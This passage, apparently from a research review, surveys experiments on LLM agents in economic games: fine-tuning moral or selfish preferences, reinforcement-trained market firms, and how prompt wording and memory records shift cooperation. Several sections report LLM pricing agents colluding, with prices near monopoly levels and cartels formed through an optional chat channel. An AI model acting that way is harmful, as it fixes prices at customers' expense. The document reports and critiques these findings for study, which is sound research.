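They wanted one agent that cares only about its own payoff and one that also asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Economists call the latter *homo moralis*. The usual formula for its utility, from the economists Alger and Weibull, is

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player did the same,

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. Take the payoffs that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used, with both players moving at once. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. The moral agent therefore cooperates if κ is above one half. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 9, it cooperates only if κ is above three quarters. Such an agent can be quite cooperative and still respond to incentives, which GPT-4o mostly failed to do.

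Lu and colleagues calculated the best strategies under each of two kinds of preference and fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of these strategies and the reasoning behind them. Both fine-tuned agents played more consistently with their assigned preferences than the original model did.

The training also carried over to other decisions. In one test, the agents considered self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people. Both agents approved of saving more lives. The self-interested agent became less willing to buy such a car when its family would be inside, while the moral agent's willingness stayed the same. GPT-4o favoured other people over itself throughout.

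In another test, the agents set prices for two competing firms. Lu and colleagues compared these prices with the competitive level, which is the Nash equilibrium of this market.

| Agent | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Highest, close to a monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive level |
| Self-interested | Moderately above the competitive level | At the competitive level |
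| Moral | Lowest of the three, but still above the competitive level | Well below the competitive level |

Firms that keep prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense, so GPT-4o's cooperative habits would have harmed more people than they helped in this market. Its prices also changed the most between the two prompts, while the moral agent's changed the least.

Lu and colleagues trained two agents from the same model by the same method, so any differences between them must come from the preferences in the training examples. This is an advantage over the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, which did not include a model fine-tuned on other content for comparison. However, Lu and colleagues' examples also included reasoning, so the agents may have learned a way of calculating as well as a preference.

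Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's self-sacrifice may come from general training to be helpful and harmless. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they started with a fully post-trained model. It shows that SFT on a small set of examples can install a moral or a selfish preference equally well. Ordinary RLHF uses a different training signal, and its annotators probably see few economic games.

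The earlier version of the paper reports that training on games improved the models' scores on safety tests for bias, resistance to manipulative prompts and unnecessary refusals. This makes an indirect effect of RLHF more plausible, because if training on games can change a model's behaviour in unrelated conversations, training on conversations might also change its behaviour in games. The size and direction of that change would still be unknown for each model.

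Attitudes to risk are trainable too. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured them in twelve models with an investment task. They point out that a language model picks tokens by the same formula that economists use for choices with some randomness:

P(option i) = e^(uᵢ) / Σ e^(uⱼ).

Economists use u for the value of an option to the person choosing, and in a language model the corresponding quantity is the score used to compute each token's probability. Researchers can therefore estimate a model's preferences from these scores instead of sampling many answers. All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees, and fine-tuning could give a model a chosen attitude to risk.

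The formula also implies that adding a third option should not change the ratio of the probabilities of the first two. The models violated this condition. Their measured preferences also changed with the prompt, so these preferences are at least partly a product of context, although the title calls them "innate".

### Training a market agent

Reinforcement learning can also give a model an economic tendency. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a market in which five firms sell the same good. Every day, each firm sets a price and orders stock at 1 dollar per unit. Customers look at a few firms and buy from the cheapest. Each firm can win customers by undercutting the others, but if they all keep doing so, prices fall below cost and firms go bankrupt.

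Finished models behaved very differently under these rules. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 and none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Karten and colleagues first tried to prevent the collapse with a prompt telling a firm that it was a "Stabilizing Firm" that must never sell below cost and should not follow competitors' price cuts. The scaffold also showed the firm its best past days. When all five firms received these instructions, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell to 7%. But when customers could compare all five prices, at least 65% of firms still failed, whichever model ran them.

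They then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. A short round of SFT on 500 synthetic examples came first. After that, the model ran firms in many simulated markets, and reinforcement learning made its actions more likely when a market had gone better than expected. The firms it competed with used a frozen copy of the original model. As in RLHF, a penalty kept the trained model near its starting point:

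penalty = 0.2 × (log π(action) − log π₀(action))²,

where π is the trained model's probability for the action and π₀ is the original model's. Without the square, the penalty turns negative whenever the trained model makes an action less likely than the original did. Karten and colleagues found that this rewarded the model for drifting away, and the training collapsed.

The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87% during training, and prices settled near 2 dollars. The model's overall score for stability, resistance to fraud, survival and profit rose from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60 and GPT 5.4 at 0.38. The score depends on which models are compared, because Karten and colleagues scale each part by the best result. It also counts firms' survival as welfare, so prices that are good for sellers and bad for customers can raise it.

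The training method helped much less in a simulated used-car market, where one dishonest seller operated under several names. The original model already spotted 88% of the fraudulent sellers, and training raised this to 92%.

This experiment shows what reinforcement learning can do when the reward depends directly on the state of the market. RLHF contains no such reward unless annotators favour answers that keep markets stable. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effects of training from those of the prompt's wording, because the trained firms seem to have kept their "Stabilizing Firm" instructions. The model may have learned to follow those instructions more reliably, rather than acquiring a tendency that would remain without them. Running the trained model with an ordinary prompt would settle this.

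The untrained competitors' survival rate also rose, from 0% to 68%, although nobody had changed their weights or told them to stabilise anything. Their rivals now held their prices, so the untrained competitors read a different market history each day before setting their own prices.

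## Changing the wording of the task

When Karten and colleagues told the firms run by Gemini to keep the market stable, far fewer of them went bankrupt, although the model's weights had not changed. Many other researchers have kept a model and its payoffs fixed and rewritten part of the prompt, such as the goal, the agent's role, the story, the names and order of the actions, or the form of the answer. If the model's choices then change by more than chance would explain, the new text must have caused the change.

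The best-known of these experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the cooperation rates they measured are now mainly of historical interest. The clearest follow-ups on models from 2025 and 2026 concern pricing.

### The stated goal

Two firms that sell similar products face a social dilemma when they set prices, since each can gain by undercutting the other. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices in such a market for 300 periods. If each unit costs 1 to make, and p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, firm 1 sells

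100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1) units.

If both firms charge 1.92, the price that a monopolist owning both would choose, each earns about 34 per period. If both charge 1.47, the Nash equilibrium, each earns about 22. If one firm cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.65 while its rival stays at 1.92, it earns about 41 and the rival earns about 20.

The agents did not know this formula and saw only past prices and their own sales and profits. Both versions of the prompt said that their top priority was to maximise long-run profit. One also warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Neither version mentioned collusion. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Prices ended above the Nash level with both, but the warning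 about profitability led to substantially higher prices and to joint profits close to a monopolist's.

The agents probably learned nothing from the remark about lower prices, because agents given the other text also knew, when asked, that they would sell more by undercutting. The remark may have changed what they focused on. The GPT-4 data come from the winter of 2023–24, but Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort.

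A direct instruction can lower prices a lot. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents that were told to avoid collusion, but not told how, lowered their prices to between about 1.03 and 1.05 dollars, which was close to cost and below the Nash equilibrium. A firm that cared only about its own profit would have charged more, so these agents gave up profit to follow the instruction.

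Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shall We Team Up*, looked for cooperation among agents that were not told to cooperate, and avoided revealing phrases such as "price war" in the prompts. In one game, 24 GPT-4 agents each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the agent closest to two thirds of the average won a dollar. Tied winners each got a dollar. The agents' choices moved closer together as the researchers allowed more rounds of discussion. The agents all chose the same number after one round of discussion when they were told to cooperate, but their choices stayed much further apart when they were told to be selfish.

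However, even a selfish agent has good reason to go along with the group in this game, so the convergence is not evidence of generosity. If everyone names the same number, everyone wins a dollar, and a player who deviates cannot win more.

The other two tests involved more conflict. In a pricing game with a competitive price of 6 and a joint-profit price of 8, firms that could not communicate settled at about 7 after 400 rounds. Firms that could talk agreed on prices and approached 8, and they did so sooner when the instructions encouraged them to cooperate. In a simulated evacuation of 100 agents, an average of 92.2 had escaped by round 30 when they could talk, compared with 88.4 when they could not and 87.4 when they could talk but had a selfish persona. These differences are small given that each figure is an average of five runs.

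Wu and colleagues argue that the agents learned from the context to cooperate, because a habit from training would have appeared at once instead of growing over many rounds. But a trained habit of returning favours, or of agreeing with other speakers, would also take time to appear. The model also mattered. In the guessing game, Claude 3 Sonnet's choices converged after one round of discussion and then spread out again after more rounds.

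*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post about newer models, reports that models from every major developer formed cartels through an optional chat channel when their only stated goal was to maximise cumulative profit. A selfish goal can therefore lead firms to cooperate, provided they meet repeatedly.

### An assigned role or preference

A prompt can also tell the agent what to care about. Horton and colleagues used one-sentence instructions, such as "You only care about fairness between players", to tell models to be fair, efficient or selfish. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek played six versions of the dictator game, 100 times each, and almost always followed the instruction. The main exceptions were DeepSeek and Llama, which rejected the equal option in a game where choosing it was also spiteful.

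Without a role, the models' choices were quite unlike those of people. Horton and colleagues then used the roles to build a more human-like population. Let each v be a list of how often one type of agent chose the left-hand option in the six games. They looked for the shares w of efficient, fair-minded and self-interested agents that minimise

‖w_E v_E + w_F v_F + w_S v_S − v_people‖².

For GPT-4o, the best mixture of roles was 37% efficient, 10% fair-minded and 53% self-interested. Averaged over the four models, such mixtures cut the squared error in predicting people's choices in new two-stage games from 0.182 to 0.094. The models' weights were unchanged, so the improvement came entirely from the roles. When a simulation assigns roles, its cooperation rate may therefore mostly reflect the mixture the researchers chose.

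Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could turn a general description of a person into suitable behaviour. They wrote 15 roles in five groups, including a "selfless philanthropist" in the altruistic group and a "ruthless equities trader" in the competitive group. The control roles were a participant in a psychology experiment, a helpful assistant and a blank role. The agents played a one-shot dictator game and six rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against programmed partners. The table gives average cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1.

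| Role | Prisoner's Dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

In both games, the agents ranked in the order expected from their roles. Without a special role, GPT-3.5 was nearly as cooperative as the cooperative group in the Prisoner's Dilemma but closer to the selfish group in the dictator game, so it would be misleading to call the model either cooperative or selfish. The prompts also stated a goal that conflicted with some of the roles. In the dictator game, even the philanthropist's prompt said that the object was to earn money for itself.

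Phelps and Russell gave the same prompts to three successive releases of GPT-3.5. In the two earlier releases, agents described as altruists cooperated less with partners who defected. In the November 2023 release, they cooperated at least 75% of the time whatever the partner did. Since the prompts were the same, this difference came from a change in the model.

### The story around the game

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, compared how much the story and the payoffs influence a model's answers. They combined five stories with the four games below and collected 300 answers to each of the 20 combinations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The numbers are the agent's own points.

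| Game | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect | Best choice for a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | Defect |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | The opposite of the other player's choice |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | The same as the other player's choice |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Cooperate |

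The stories described a summit between two countries, a meeting between two chief executives, talks on environmental rules, two colleagues competing for promotion, and two friends choosing a code of conduct. GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs. With the first four stories, it usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift and cooperated in the other two games, but with the story about friends, it cooperated in all four games.

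Lorè and Heydari also scored how much each game and each story helped to predict a model's choices. On average, a game scored about three times as high as a story for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, a story scored about three times as high as a game, and for Llama 2 the two were similar. But GPT-3.5's scores add up to only about 0.05, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4, so neither the story nor the game helped much to predict GPT-3.5's choices. It often defected even in Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating is best for everyone.

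The effect of friendship is hard to interpret because that story also changed the goal. The chief executives were told to seek the largest profit for their firm, while the friends were told to choose what was best for the friendship and their personal values, and that the points measured this. An agent that took the instructions literally could treat the same numbers differently in the two stories. To separate the effect of friendship from that of the goal, an experimenter would have to tell some friends to maximise their own money and some executives to protect a relationship.

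Later models may respond less to the story. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested six leading models in Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma, using instructions from human studies, and found them more rigid and less sensitive to context than people. However, o1-mini free-rode less often when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the public goods game as a community project, so some sensitivity remains.

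### The names and order of the actions

Lorè and Heydari called the actions "C" and "D" in every prompt and always described C first in the rules. These letters are the usual textbook abbreviations for cooperating and defecting, so the labels could have affected all their results. In experiments by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, giving the actions neutral names was enough to end the larger models' steady cooperation.

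Phelps and Russell guarded against this by randomising such details. They named the actions with colours, number words or numerals, and swapped the names and the order at random. They also varied the partner's pronoun, whether the text was in capitals, and whether the agent had to explain its choices. They drew 30 random combinations for each of the 15 roles, which gave 450 simulated participants.

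In their statistical analysis, participants in the same group differed with a standard deviation of about 0.99 in the log-odds of cooperating. For a participant who would otherwise cooperate half the time, an increase of one standard deviation raises the rate to about 73%. By comparison, a competitive role lowered the rate from 50% to about 31% in the analysis's reference condition. Some of the variation between participants comes from differences between the three roles in each group, not from labels and layout. Still, details that most experimenters would consider irrelevant may have influenced GPT-3.5 about as much as its assigned character did.

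Describing an option as the status quo can also make agents more likely to choose it. Horton and colleagues asked agents to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, and presented each of four possible divisions in turn as the status quo. This label multiplied an option's odds of being chosen over any other option by about 1.4 for GPT-4o and by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The answer format

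Experimenters often restrict answers to a format that is easy to record. Lorè and Heydari told their models to think step by step but to reply with a single letter, which left no room to write out the steps. Li and Shirado later found that GPT-4o's contributions fell sharply when it had to write out its reasoning first, so the low cooperation Lorè and Heydari saw in some games might have been even lower if their models had written out the steps.

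In a repeated game, the answer format can also determine what the agent reads later. Fish and colleagues had each agent write down its plans, which the scaffold put into its next prompt. To test whether these plans affected prices, they returned to early periods of the finished runs, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again with the same weights and market history.

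This raised prices by an average of 0.039, or almost a tenth of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. The increase was 0.058 for agents whose original instructions mentioned undercutting and 0.020 for agents with the warning about profitability, which may already have been inclined to avoid price wars. The researchers had also erased the agent's notes, which could have affected its price. But implanting plans to undercut the competitor lowered prices, so the content of the plans must have mattered.

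Some models don't always answer in the required form, and leaving out those cases can bias the average. GPT-3.5 refused to play or gave an invalid answer in about 15% of the control group's Prisoner's Dilemma games, compared with 4% of the cooperative group's. If the model refused more often when it would otherwise have defected, the control group's measured cooperation rate is too high.

### Recognising a familiar game

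A model has probably read many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it recognises the game, it may repeat a textbook answer instead of working out what to do. That answer could be the advice to defect or the lesson that both players do better if they both cooperate, so recognition might raise or lower the cooperation rate.

The simplest precaution against a model recognising the game is to disguise it. Gao and Raffo never mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma, prisons or crime in their prompts. They told the models to maximise their payoff over 100 rounds, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and, when only one player defected, 4 for the defector and 0 for the other. Several models still cooperated far more than people did, so seeing the game's name cannot explain their high rates of cooperation. A model could still recognise the game from its payoffs, or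 from the letters C and D if the prompts used them.

Random payoffs are a stricter test because a model can't have memorised the answer to a newly generated game. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* criticises earlier tests for using only named games whose solutions appear throughout the training text. When the researchers added solved examples to the prompt, the model's success rate on games with two actions per player fell from 34% to 10%. They suggest the model copied the pattern of the examples instead of calculating the answer.

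*CHBench* (2025), a benchmark with four classic games and eleven random ones, defends the use of classic games by arguing that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a whole class of games, so a model cannot have seen the answer to a particular one. This argument works for games whose solution depends on the exact payoffs. But a selfish player should defect in every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that recognises the type needs no calculation.

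Recognising a game doesn't always determine how a model plays it, either. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 for its reasons, it tended to describe every game as a Prisoner's Dilemma, including the Stag Hunt. Yet it usually cooperated in the Stag Hunt and defected in the real Prisoner's Dilemma, so it was responding to the payoffs even when it misnamed the game. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues against pure memorisation, because the models it tested in repeated games had distinct styles of play that succeeded under different conditions.

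Horton and colleagues tested for memorisation by rewriting a well-known survey question. It asks how fair it is for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars after a snowstorm, and about 82% of the original respondents called this unfair. They asked GPT-4 the question with six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four sizes of price increase. They then translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions about other goods and events, and ten more meant to produce different answers.

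Right-leaning personas generally found the increases fairer in all three sets, as they had with the original question, though in the translations liberals judged them slightly fairer than moderates did. So GPT-4 had not just memorised one survey. But all the new versions were still about price increases, and the model could have learned from its training text how socialists and libertarians usually talk about them.

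An experimenter can also hide the payoff rule. In 2026, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a shared resource that agents harvest by choosing how much effort to make. Each agent's catch is proportional to its effort and the remaining stock R, and after the harvest the stock grows by

r × R × (1 − R/K),

where r is the growth rate and K is the largest stock that the environment can support. The agents don't see these equations. They have to learn the consequences of their actions from their own results and those of their peers, and they start with either altruistic or selfish instructions. Gupta and colleagues hope that this will stop models from retrieving known strategies. The disadvantage is that an agent which takes little may be showing restraint or may simply not understand how much it could take.

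### From wording effects to trained tendencies

If new wording changes an agent's choice, context is one cause of that choice. Training can still be a cause too, because it determines how the model responds to the wording. According to Phelps and Russell, an earlier version of Horton's study found that assigned preferences affected the choices of newer GPT-3 models but not older ones. The newer models must have gained the ability to act on an instruction such as "You only care about your own payoff" during their development, but the comparison doesn't show which stage of training was responsible.

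Leaving out all instructions does not remove the influence of training either. A chat model with no assigned role may still behave as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. The "spontaneous" cooperation that Wu and colleagues observed could depend on that default role. They accept that models learn habits from human text and human feedback.

A choice that a model makes under many paraphrases of a task is better evidence of a tendency than a choice it makes under one wording. Suppose two models each cooperate in 70% of decisions across ten wordings. The first cooperates about 70% of the time under every wording, while the second always cooperates under seven wordings and never under the other three. Only the first model has a tendency to cooperate that does not depend on the wording.

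Collecting more answers to one wording can't replace testing more wordings. If cooperation rates differ between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 30 randomly chosen wordings has a standard error of about 4 points, while the average over 10,000 answers to a single wording could easily be 20 points away from the model's general rate. Lorè and Heydari collected 300 answers per prompt but wrote only one version of each story, so their results have this weakness.

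The paraphrases must also vary the feature that the model may be responding to. A model that responds to the word "Cooperate" will look consistent across a hundred stories if they all contain that word.

Even a tendency that passes all these tests could come from any stage of training. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* found that each model family had a stable style across its two games, and attributes this to choices in both pretraining and alignment, but it compared only finished models and so cannot separate the effects of the two stages. The political pattern that Horton and colleagues found is among the most stable results of this kind, yet GPT-4 could have learned it from political writing in pretraining, without training on human ratings.

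## Changing what the agent remembers

In a repeated game, every round adds to the record the agent reads before its next choice. The scaffold can show more or fewer past rounds, and in a large simulation it picks a few memories from a long list. An experimenter can also alter the record so the agent reads about events that never happened.

Changing what an agent remembers can turn a model that nearly always cooperates into one that nearly always defects. The events in the agent's memory record seem to matter more than the record's length, but researchers have hardly tested how the selection of memories affects cooperation.

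### Showing more rounds

*The Memory Curse* tested seven open models with histories of different lengths. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a simplified trust game, in which two players each cooperate or defect. The prompt told the agents to maximise their long-run total payoff and gave a 99% chance of another round. It showed them the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The agents wrote out their reasoning before each choice, and the researchers ran every combination three times.

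The table gives the cooperation rate with 2 rounds shown, followed by the rate with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
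| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |

Cooperation fell as the record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations, which the researchers call "cursed". They call the other ten "immune". The falls averaged 42 points and ranged from 3 for Mistral to 85 for GPT-OSS-120B, both in the trust game. GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral declined in every game, while every other model was cursed in some games and immune in others. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either 2 or 80 rounds shown, but almost stopped cooperating in the other three games.

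Cooperation rates in the Traveler's Dilemma can exaggerate the damage. Players could claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, and only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation. Qwen's cooperation rate fell from 89% to 8%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. Its agents had probably settled on claims of 4, which is far better for both players than the Nash equilibrium of 2.

Showing an agent even a few more rounds of history may reduce cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its Prisoner's Dilemma decisions when shown 2 rounds, 36.2% when shown 5 and 20.6% when shown 80. One reason could be that a longer record is more likely to contain a defection. Suppose two players each defect by chance in 1% of decisions. A record of 2 rounds has a 4% chance of containing a defection, while a record of 80 rounds has an 80% chance. An agent that retaliates whenever it sees a defection will retaliate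 much more often with the longer record, and each retaliation stays in the prompt for another 80 rounds.

One exception to the pattern is Llama 2, which became more cooperative with a longer record in the experiment by Fontana and colleagues. All seven models in *The Memory Curse* had already finished training, so the experiment can't show whether training made them react to long records this way. But the later comparison of checkpoints by Liu and colleagues suggests that post-training enlarges the effect.

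The researchers also gave players in the same game records of different lengths. In the trust game, one player saw 2 rounds and its partner saw 80. The player with the longer record cooperated 10 to 28 points less often in all five models tested. The two players have different payoffs, so their roles may account for some of the gap. In the public goods game, where everyone has the same payoffs, one player that saw 2 rounds played with two that saw 80. The player with the shorter record cooperated 33 points more often than its partners in GPT-OSS-20B and 22 points more often in Mistral, but the gap was about 5 points or less in the other three models.

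### Replacing the events in the record

A longer record tends to contain more defections, so its length and content usually change together. To separate the two in the trust game, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced all except the most recent ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated.

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 60 invented, 20 real |
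|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% | 24.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% | 53.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% | 29.8% |

Every model cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with either 80 real rounds or only 2 real rounds. A long record can therefore increase cooperation if its contents are good enough, so length can't be the only cause of the decline. Length may still have an effect, but testing that would require comparing long and short records with equivalent contents.

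Recent events seem to matter more than old ones. When 60 of the 80 rounds in its record showed perfect cooperation, Gemma still cooperated only a quarter of the time. With 40 invented rounds, it cooperated 10.6% of the time, almost as rarely as with a completely real record.

The invented rounds changed the agent's own past moves as well as its partner's. An agent that reads them may trust its partner more or just repeat what it appears to have done 78 times before. Records in which only the partner had cooperated would help distinguish these explanations.

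In the Traveler's Dilemma, the researchers also tried an invented record that mixed rounds of lowest claims with rounds of highest claims. With 2 real rounds at the end, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3% of the time after the mixed record and 42% after a purely cooperative one. For Mistral, the figures were 29% and 52%. But Gemma cooperated 94% of the time even with the mixed record, so defections in the record don't always end cooperation.

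### Reasoning about the record

Cooperation declines less when agents don't write out their reasoning. The researchers repeated the games but told the agents to give only their action. Averaged over all 28 combinations, going from 2 to 80 rounds lowered cooperation from 77% to 50% with written reasoning and from 75% to 60% without it.

For each model, the paper emphasises the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most. When Llama-3.3-70B saw 80 rounds, for example, it cooperated in 100% of trust game decisions without reasoning and 6.9% with it. However, reasoning raised cooperation in four of the 28 combinations at 80 rounds. Gemma never contributed to the public good without reasoning but contributed 53% of the time with it.

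A model that answers without reasoning may hardly use the record of past rounds. Llama-3.3-70B without reasoning cooperated in every decision in all four games, whether it saw 2 rounds or 80. This could reflect trust, or the model could be giving the same answer whatever its partner had done. The figures for 3 rounds without reasoning look doubtful, because Gemma's contribution rate was 0% with 2 rounds, 79% with 3 and 0% with 5, and several other models' rates at 3 rounds are very close to their rates with reasoning.

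To find out what had changed in the agents' thinking, the researchers counted words in their written reasoning. One list contained forward-looking terms such as "future" and "mutual benefit", and another contained terms such as "risk", "betray" and "pattern". When agents were shown 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the matches in the immune combinations and 34% in the cursed ones. The counts are crude, because "consistently" counts toward the second list even when an agent is describing a partner who consistently cooperates. Agents whose partners defect will also write less about mutual benefit, so the decline in cooperation could have caused the change in wording, rather than the reverse.

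### Training an agent to look ahead

The researchers then tested whether forward-looking reasoning could prevent the decline. They trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of written reasoning from the public goods game. They selected the examples that another language model had scored highest for attention to the future. They did not filter by the action chosen, but 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation.

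| Game, with 80 rounds shown | Original Mistral | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

The adapter greatly increased cooperation in all four games, although its training examples came from only one. The paper presents this as evidence that Mistral learned a general way of reasoning instead of a particular answer. But according to the published rules, the cooperative action had the same label, A0, in three of the games, so a model that had only learned to answer "A0" would have cooperated in all three. The main text instead labels the actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma "Option A" and "Option B".

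The Traveler's Dilemma provides better evidence, because A0 is its lowest claim and cooperation means choosing A3. The adapter also worked in that game, but less reliably. With 5, 20 or 40 rounds shown, between 12% and 25% of runs ended with the players undercutting each other.

The training may still have taught Mistral to cooperate, with the forward-looking style contributing little. Training an adapter on equally cooperative reasoning that doesn't mention the future would test this. Either way, the experiment shows that a small amount of SFT can change how a model responds to a record of the same length.

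### Agents that can move away

In another experiment, a single remembered interaction was enough to end most cooperation. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, placed 100 agents on a square plane with joined opposite edges. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the decisions for all of them. In each of 500 steps, every agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate or defect, then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with all agents within 50 units. Its payoff from each neighbour was

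base payoff / (1 + distance).

The base payoff was 1 each for two cooperators and −1 each for two defectors. If only one player defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −2. Cooperators therefore do best close together. An agent surrounded by defectors does better to leave, because an agent with no neighbours loses nothing.

Each agent's prompt contained random scores for five personality traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism, and up to three of the agent's most recent interactions with each neighbour. In a separate set of runs, Hishiki and colleagues left out the personality scores.

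| Past interactions shown | Cooperation with personality scores | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

When agents had personality scores, their average number of neighbours also fell, from 17.6 to 2.5. Agents scattered at random would have had about 3.1, so those with the longest memories kept slightly apart. Without the scores, most agents kept cooperating when they remembered one or two interactions, but only about half did when they remembered three. Hishiki and colleagues describe cooperation in these runs as broadly maintained, which overstates the result for three interactions.

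Remembering three interactions lowered cooperation by 82 points when the prompt included personality scores and by 45 points when it didn't. Hishiki and colleagues think that agents with low agreeableness or high neuroticism start to defect and spread distrust to the rest. In support, they found that when agents remembered one interaction, more agreeable agents cooperated more (a correlation of 0.55) and more neurotic ones cooperated less (−0.23).

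But a prompt that mentions neuroticism might make any agent worry about exploitation, whatever its score. Giving every agent the same average scores would separate the effect of personality differences from the effect of mentioning personality.

Hishiki and colleagues also measured the emotional tone of sentences about the past in the agents' explanations. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average fell from 0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with a memory of three interactions. In the first 30 steps alone, it fell from 0.49 to −0.09, which they take as evidence that the model itself interprets longer memories more negatively. However, 30 steps may be long enough for defection to spread, and agents that meet more defectors have more bad experiences to describe.

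The paper describes Gemini 2.0 Flash as aligned through extensive RLHF and credits its "cooperative disposition" for the results obtained without personality scores. The experiment can't show where that disposition came from, because it used only one finished model.

### Why the studies disagree about zero memory

In Hishiki and colleagues' simulation, agents with no memory cooperated about 90% of the time or more, but in *The Memory Curse*, agents with no history usually defected. Their cooperation rates ranged from 3% to 82% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and six of the seven models contributed less than 12% of the time in the public goods game.

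"Zero memory" means different things in these two studies. In *The Memory Curse*, agents with no history knew nothing about how the other player had behaved. Hishiki and colleagues' agents could see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting, which amounts to seeing its last move. They were more like the agents in *The Memory Curse* that saw one past round, all of which cooperated at least 99% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hishiki and colleagues' agents could also move away from a defector instead of defecting in return.

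The amount of reasoning differed too. Hishiki and colleagues asked for only one or two sentences, and their answer format put the explanation after the action, so the model may have chosen before explaining. In *The Memory Curse*, agents with no history cooperated in 87% to 100% of Prisoner's Dilemma decisions when they answered without reasoning, so having no history was not enough to make them defect.

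These differences don't explain why one remembered interaction did so much damage in Hishiki and colleagues' simulation. One possible reason is that the record listed the payoff from each interaction, while the description of current neighbours gave only their strategies. With the record, the agent could see a loss as a number in its prompt instead of having to infer it.

### Erasing a record of defection

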